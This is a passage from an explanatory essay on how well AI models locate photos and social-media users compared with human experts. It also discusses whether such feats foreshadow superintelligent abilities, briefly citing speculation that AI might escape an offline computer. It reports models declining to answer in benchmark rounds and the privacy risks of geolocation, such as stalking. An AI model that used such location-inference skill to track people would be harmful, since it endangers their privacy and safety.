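| Best model's result | 91.2% | 4,352 points | 37.0 km |

Some of these differences make Anthropic's result more impressive. The players could look around and move through the scene, while each model saw one still photo. A player who recognized a town could also find it on the map and click, but a model had to give its latitude and longitude without a map.

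The type of photo probably helped the models, though. People upload pictures of places they visit, and o3's results had already shown that AI does best where tourists take many photos. Street View includes long stretches of road that hardly anyone would photograph. On Flickr photos, champions couldn't use their knowledge of Google's cameras, but they would see more landmarks, so we can't tell whether their median error would be above or below 151 kilometers.

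The best players are also only a small part of the Champion Division. In a game with ten million players, the top 0.01 percent would be a thousand people, and most of them would never reach a world final. In the test by Mao and colleagues, the finalists' average corresponds to an error of 70 kilometers. This figure is not a median and uses the better of two guesses, but it suggests that the best players are well ahead of a typical Champion.

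The Mythos models' lead is still large enough that real skill is probably the best explanation. A median error of 37 kilometers is a quarter of the players' figure, and the models had less information per scene. But only those two models have such a lead. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a median error of 181 kilometers, slightly worse than the 174 of Master Division players, and the smaller Sonnet 5 had a median error of 384. Anthropic attributes the jump to better vision and knowledge of the world. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, while the two weaker models were distracted by a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand.

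*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports a much smaller test. They collected ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, and removed the location data. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 kilometers. The median was 259 kilometers for Gemini and 420 for the Chinese model DeepSeek. The fact-checkers compared these results with the same 151 kilometers, but warned that ten photos and a single run could easily mislead.

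With ten photos, the median is the midpoint between the fifth-best and sixth-best guesses. ChatGPT placed six photos within a kilometer, so its median would have been under a kilometer however far off the other four were. Gemini placed five within 25 kilometers, so its sixth-best guess must have been about 500 kilometers off. One more guess within 25 kilometers would have cut its median from 259 kilometers to less than 25.

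GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao finished ahead of ChatGPT on points, in first and second place, because they were more consistent across the ten photos. Unlike Anthropic's models, ChatGPT could search the web. For a photo of the Chilean coast, it found a government document that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir.

The fact-checkers had ranked the photos by difficulty beforehand, but the models' results often didn't match that ranking. The photo they thought easiest showed a Los Angeles street with a landmark and a clear bus stop sign, and Gemini placed it in Japan. This is a reason to be careful with Alexander's claim that no human could place his rocks, because how hard a photo is for people may not predict how hard it is for a model.

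### Refusals

Mao and colleagues allowed the models to reply "I do not know" but gave such replies zero points, the same score as using up all 40 steps without answering. Across all 23 models, 45.7 percent of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly for these two reasons. Any guess would have earned some points, so declining was always a mistake under these rules.

This rule changes the ranking of the models considerably. On the 80 locations that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points and Grok 4.3 only 1,547. But on the scenes they answered, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every time. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 may have answered only the easier scenes, so the higher averages don't prove that they were better than GPT-5.4, but their low overall averages don't show that they were bad at recognizing places either. Human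 champions have no reason to leave a round blank, since they have to guess before the minute runs out.

### The exact spot

Bellingcat has been testing models because its investigators need to know exactly where someone took a photo. In June 2025 it ran 500 tests, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked first, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. By August, Google's AI Mode had moved into first place.

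Postma and Ramalho made the test harder in October 2026 with their 52 unpublished photos. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 kilometers, and several placed at least ten (19 percent) within one kilometer. None came close to reliably finding the exact spot, and Postma and Ramalho concluded that trustworthy work still needs people.

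Their results fit Anthropic's better than the opposing conclusions suggest. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometers on the Flickr photos, but it placed only 23.7 percent of them within a kilometer. Models with similar medians can also differ in how often they get that close. Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had median errors of 384 and 385 kilometers, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7 percent of the photos within a kilometer and Sonnet 5 only 9.9 percent.

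Comparisons also differ in which humans the AI is measured against. A championship player has a minute to guess, and landing within 70 kilometers is a very good result. A fact-checker, as 澎湃新闻 describes the work, takes as long as needed to compare buildings, roads and landforms with satellite maps by eye until the exact coordinates are certain. Beating the player's 151 kilometers therefore doesn't show that a model is better than the fact-checker.

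## Does the test show that superhuman abilities are hard to foresee?

Alexander tested o3 because of an older dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. Some writers expect it to perform feats that sound like magic, such as escaping from a computer with no network connection or building nanomachines from simple parts. Skeptics answer that such feats may be physically impossible, in which case intelligence wouldn't help.

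In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies with the example of a chimp that climbs a tree and feels safe because it can't see how a human could reach it there. But humans have arrows, ladders, chainsaws and helicopters. The chimp could never have thought of a helicopter, let alone judged how likely one was. If a superintelligence is as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps, it will have options we can't think of either, and our confidence that something is impossible is weak evidence that it is.

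The other side rejects the comparison with chimps. The step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain, because humans can imagine far more than they can do. Nobody can build a starship, for example, but people often tell stories about them. If a superintelligence built one, we would be impressed but not baffled. Perhaps it could build nothing as inconceivable to us as a helicopter is to a chimp.

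*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents both positions. Dogs and chimps have little hope of comprehending human powers, but a superintelligence must obey the same physics as we do, so its inventions "may end up looking familiar rather than alien". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up the physics objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, considers technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. Any such list can include only technologies that people can already imagine. Evidence that some abilities are beyond our imagination has to come from abilities that astonished people when they appeared, and o3's skill at locating photos looked like one of these.

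But people can be surprised without a gap in intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", yet they also think that trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. People then were presumably as intelligent as we are, but they lacked the discoveries that came in between.

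### Alexander's retreat

Alexander wrote that o3 at first made him viscerally feel he was "in the chimp's world, staring at the helicopter". By the end of the essay he was calmer, because o3 seemed to use cues that people understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the color of the sky, and it failed to locate some pictures. He decided that it was "just very, very smart". But he then distrusted his relief, wondering whether everything feels ordinary once it has happened and whether he would end up dismissing any feat as "simple pattern-matching".

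One of Alexander's two reasons for relief is stronger than the other. The list of cues comes mostly from o3's own explanations, which may not describe how it found the places. The failures are firmer evidence because they don't depend on those explanations, but they show only that the ability has limits. An ability with limits can still be hard to foresee, as a helicopter would be for a chimp.

Recording predictions beforehand would address Alexander's worry about hindsight. If he had collected his readers' predictions, he would now have a record of what they expected before they got used to o3's abilities. They might, for example, have given o3 a 2 percent chance of locating the rocks and an 80 percent chance of locating the house.

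People may have been surprised because they misjudged how much information a picture holds, or because they hadn't noticed what a released model could already do. The chimp argument depends on a much stronger claim, that an AI could use methods beyond human understanding.

### How much information a picture holds

The people who suspected o3 of reading hidden GPS data understood the claim that it had identified Piper's beach from a photo. They didn't believe the photo contained enough information to do that, and Alexander's results suggest they were wrong.

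A rough calculation shows how little information a location takes. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, and the Llano Estacado, at 300 by 100 miles, covers about 78,000 of them. If each clue rules out half of the remaining land, the number of clues needed is:

log₂(149,000,000 / 78,000) ≈ 10.9

So eleven yes-or-no clues are enough to narrow the whole world down to the Llano Estacado. For the rocks in Nepal, o3 gave a margin of 8 kilometers, which is a circle of about 200 square kilometers. Narrowing the world down to that circle takes about 20 clues, which doesn't seem like many to find in a photograph.

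Real clues overlap, because dry grass and a dry climate tend to go together, so o3 would need more than eleven. But people take more photos in some places than in others, and a busy trekking trail is a likelier location than most, which reduces the number needed. The calculation also explains why the lawn photo was hard to place. Such a common grass rules out very little, and intelligence can't supply clues that a picture lacks. The skeptics are right that there is a limit, but the commenters who alleged cheating misjudged where it was. Their mistake is a reason to be wary of claims that a task is impossible on the available evidence.

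Alexander's own favorite among his readers' tests was a picture of Tianducheng, a Chinese housing development that imitates Paris. o3 named it correctly.

Alexander argued in the Astral Codex Ten follow-up that people misjudge other people in the same way. If Trevor Rainbolt's skill is anything like what his clips suggest, he is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp. Anyone who didn't expect a human to be able to locate a patch of blue sky should then expect even bigger surprises from a superintelligence.

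I think the inference is partly right. People who can't judge the limits of human skill at a game will probably be no better at judging a machine's. But Rainbolt explains much of his strategy in videos, and other players can learn it, whereas a chimp couldn't learn to build a helicopter from an explanation. Rainbolt shows that a skill can look impossible to people who haven't practiced it, even when they are capable of understanding it.

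### Who saw it coming

People had noticed o3's skill at geolocation before Piper's post. BGR (2025), a technology news site, reported on 17 April that the skill was going viral, and a day later PetaPixel passed on examples that TechCrunch had gathered from X users. Goedecke is therefore wrong to say that o3 had been out for two weeks before the post "without anyone noticing how good it was at geolocation".

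Goedecke's broader worry, that current models have abilities nobody has found, is still reasonable. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3’s GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, quotes a maxim from the blogger Gwern Branwen: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence." A model's failures may mean only that nobody has prompted it in the right way. Romero thought o3 illustrated this because it seemed to need Piper's long prompt to play very well, though he wondered whether he was giving the prompt too much weight. He probably was, since Goedecke found no benefit from it. Users discovered o3's skill within days by asking ordinary questions, so it is a poor example of a hidden ability.

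Researchers had also built a system with this skill well before o3. Haas, Skreta and colleagues describe one in *PIGEON* (2023) that began as a project by three Stanford graduate students. They trained it on 400,000 images from 100,000 Street View locations. They started with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, and trained it further with captions about each place's region, climate, season and which side of the road people drive on. They then divided the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders, and trained PIGEON to choose the right cell for each scene.

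Scoring each choice simply as right or wrong would treat the neighboring district as no better than another continent. The students gave nearby cells partial credit instead:

yᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75)

Here dᵢ is the distance in kilometers from the true location to the center of cell i, and d₀ is the distance to the center of the correct cell. The correct cell gets a credit of 1. A cell whose center is 75 kilometers farther away gets 0.37, and one 300 kilometers farther gets 0.02. To turn cells into coordinates, PIGEON takes the five most likely cells, compares the scene with groups of training images from each, and outputs the location of the best match.

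PIGEON's median error on 5,000 new locations was 44 kilometers. In a simpler version of the system, replacing the four-image panorama, which showed all directions, with a single image raised the median error from 61 to 131 kilometers. PIGEON outperformed Champion Division players in a blind trial of 458 matches, then won all six games against a leading professional. Windows Central's *New AI pinpoints your exact location from one photo* identifies the professional as Rainbolt. So AI had beaten the game's most famous player more than a year before o3 came out.

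The public warnings date from then too. Brumfiel (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts*, reports for NPR that PIGEON placed a personal photo from a backcountry trail in Yellowstone to within about 35 miles. This was sixteen months before Alexander's similar experiment with the Nepalese trail. PIGEON also made similar mistakes, such as mistaking the Snake River Canyon in Idaho for a lookalike gorge in New Zealand, much as o3 later mistook a Michigan house for one in Minnesota.

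Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Brumfiel that the technology would become more powerful, and worried about stalkers and about governments checking where people had traveled. Schneier (2023), in *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos*, also expected it to improve. Haas and colleagues kept their trained model private to prevent misuse, and noted that others had already used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, for geolocation. They also believed that theirs was the first leading paper in the field in five years without military funding. The US military had therefore been paying for research on this ability long before Alexander's post.

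Daniel Kang drew the natural conclusion in a comment that Alexander published. The demonstration gives people a visceral feeling for what AI can do, Kang wrote, but it "shouldn't update you very much". AlphaGo, the AI that mastered the board game Go, had shown around 2016 that a system with enough data on one task can crush humans at it. Bayesian inference, written here with odds, supports Kang:

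new odds = old odds × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The o3 test is very weak evidence that a superintelligence would do things we can't imagine. Anyone who knew about PIGEON would have expected some AI to be very good at locating photos by 2025, whether or not that claim was true.

This works less well for o3 in particular. The Stanford students built PIGEON to locate scenes, while o3 is a general-purpose model, and Kang could only suppose that OpenAI had trained it for the task. Alexander reported that people who know how o3 was trained were amazed too. Kang also expected o3's successor to do even better on every task with easily checked answers, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse on Goedecke's photos. It was easy to foresee that some AI would learn to locate photos, but much harder to predict which model would do it or whether the next one would be as good.

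### Methods beyond understanding

o3 provides almost no evidence for the strong claim about helicopters. Nobody has traced how it gets from pixels to a place name, but that doesn't mean its method is beyond human understanding. PIGEON also locates photos, and people can follow its design, even if they can't say exactly what its trained network picks up in an image.

In a set of slides, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational, as in chess; intrinsic, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. His thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". Geolocation seems to me more like chess than most tasks are, because a model can absorb far more pictures than a person could look at, and each one may help. I wouldn't be surprised if AI ended up far ahead of people at it. But people can learn from a machine they can't beat, as professional chess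 players regularly do by studying with chess programs.

A real equivalent of the helicopter would be something like a model that could reliably locate Alexander's dorm room from cues that experts couldn't find even when they knew the answer. o3 didn't come close with that room. In the replies to *What's up with AI's vision* (Bartosik, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, one user reported that o3 had identified a neighborhood in Budapest from a photo of a single room with some items on a table. But this is only one anecdote, and the items may have contained ordinary clues.

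### Good at beaches, bad at stairs

Bartosik was puzzled to read in the same week that o3 was excellent at GeoGuessr and that it could hardly make sense of screenshots from Pokémon Red, a 1990s video game. For him, finding a staircase in the game is much easier than working out where a photo was taken.

*Research Notes* (2025), the second report, describes an anonymous author's runs of o3 and two other models on the game. The player starts in a bedroom and has to leave by the stairs. The models usually mistook the bed or a plant for the stairs, walked straight to it, and spent 50 to 70 actions or more wandering around. o3 once spent hundreds of actions in the bedroom, mistaking the bed for a staircase. On another try it went directly to the real stairs, which the author had never seen any other model do.

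o3 had trouble partly because its vision was poor and partly because it kept relying on its own earlier statements when the screen plainly contradicted them. It similarly tended to stick to its first guesses about photos.

Bartosik's readers suggested several reasons for the contrast. The web has far fewer labeled screenshots of old games than captioned photos. Photos are also full of small textures, which AI vision tends to favor, while pixel art makes sense only as a whole. Another reader, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the weakness went beyond pixel art and that models struggle to work out what a picture implies for their next move.

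Some of these gaps have since closed. Anthropic's Fable has finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, in just over 50 hours using only what was on the screen. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed, but that their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. Both companies have released newer models since.

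This unevenness is a problem for the chimp argument, which puts all minds on a single scale. Alexander's imaginary speculator talks of people being "800 IQ points too dumb" to see how something could be done. In April 2025 o3 was about level with a very strong GeoGuessr player but well below a child at finding the stairs, so it had no single position on such a scale. This makes forecasting harder because people can't tell from their own experience which feat will be hard for a model, even though they can easily imagine both.

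### From photos to text

If people underestimate what a photo gives away, they may underestimate other traces too. Anthropic tested this in September 2026 with a public collection of Twitter posts from 2010. Models had to estimate where each of 1,697 anonymized users lived from a week of posts, and they could search the web under restrictions. The table sets their median errors beside those from the company's photo test:

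| Model | Text (km) | Photos (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 | 37.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 | 181 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 | 385 |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 | 384 |

Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gives a median error of 727 kilometers. When the models saw only a user's pseudonym, they did no better than that kind of guess, so they hadn't simply memorized the collection.

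A guess that is 20 kilometers off is usually still in the right metropolitan area. At least one model came within a kilometer of home for 135 users, or 8 percent. Of these, 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a street or a campus building. Anthropic attributed another 23 mostly to luck. The models located the remaining 17, 1 percent of all users, from dialect, slang and local topics alone. These cases are the closest counterpart to Alexander's bare rocks, and they also relied on cues that people understand.

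Anthropic had no human results for comparison, so nobody knows whether a skilled investigator would have done better or worse with the same posts. The two columns do show that one ability can be a poor predictor of another. Sonnet 5's median error was ten times Mythos Preview's on photos but only about one and a half times on text. Anthropic suspects that its restrictions held back the strongest models, which may partly explain this difference.
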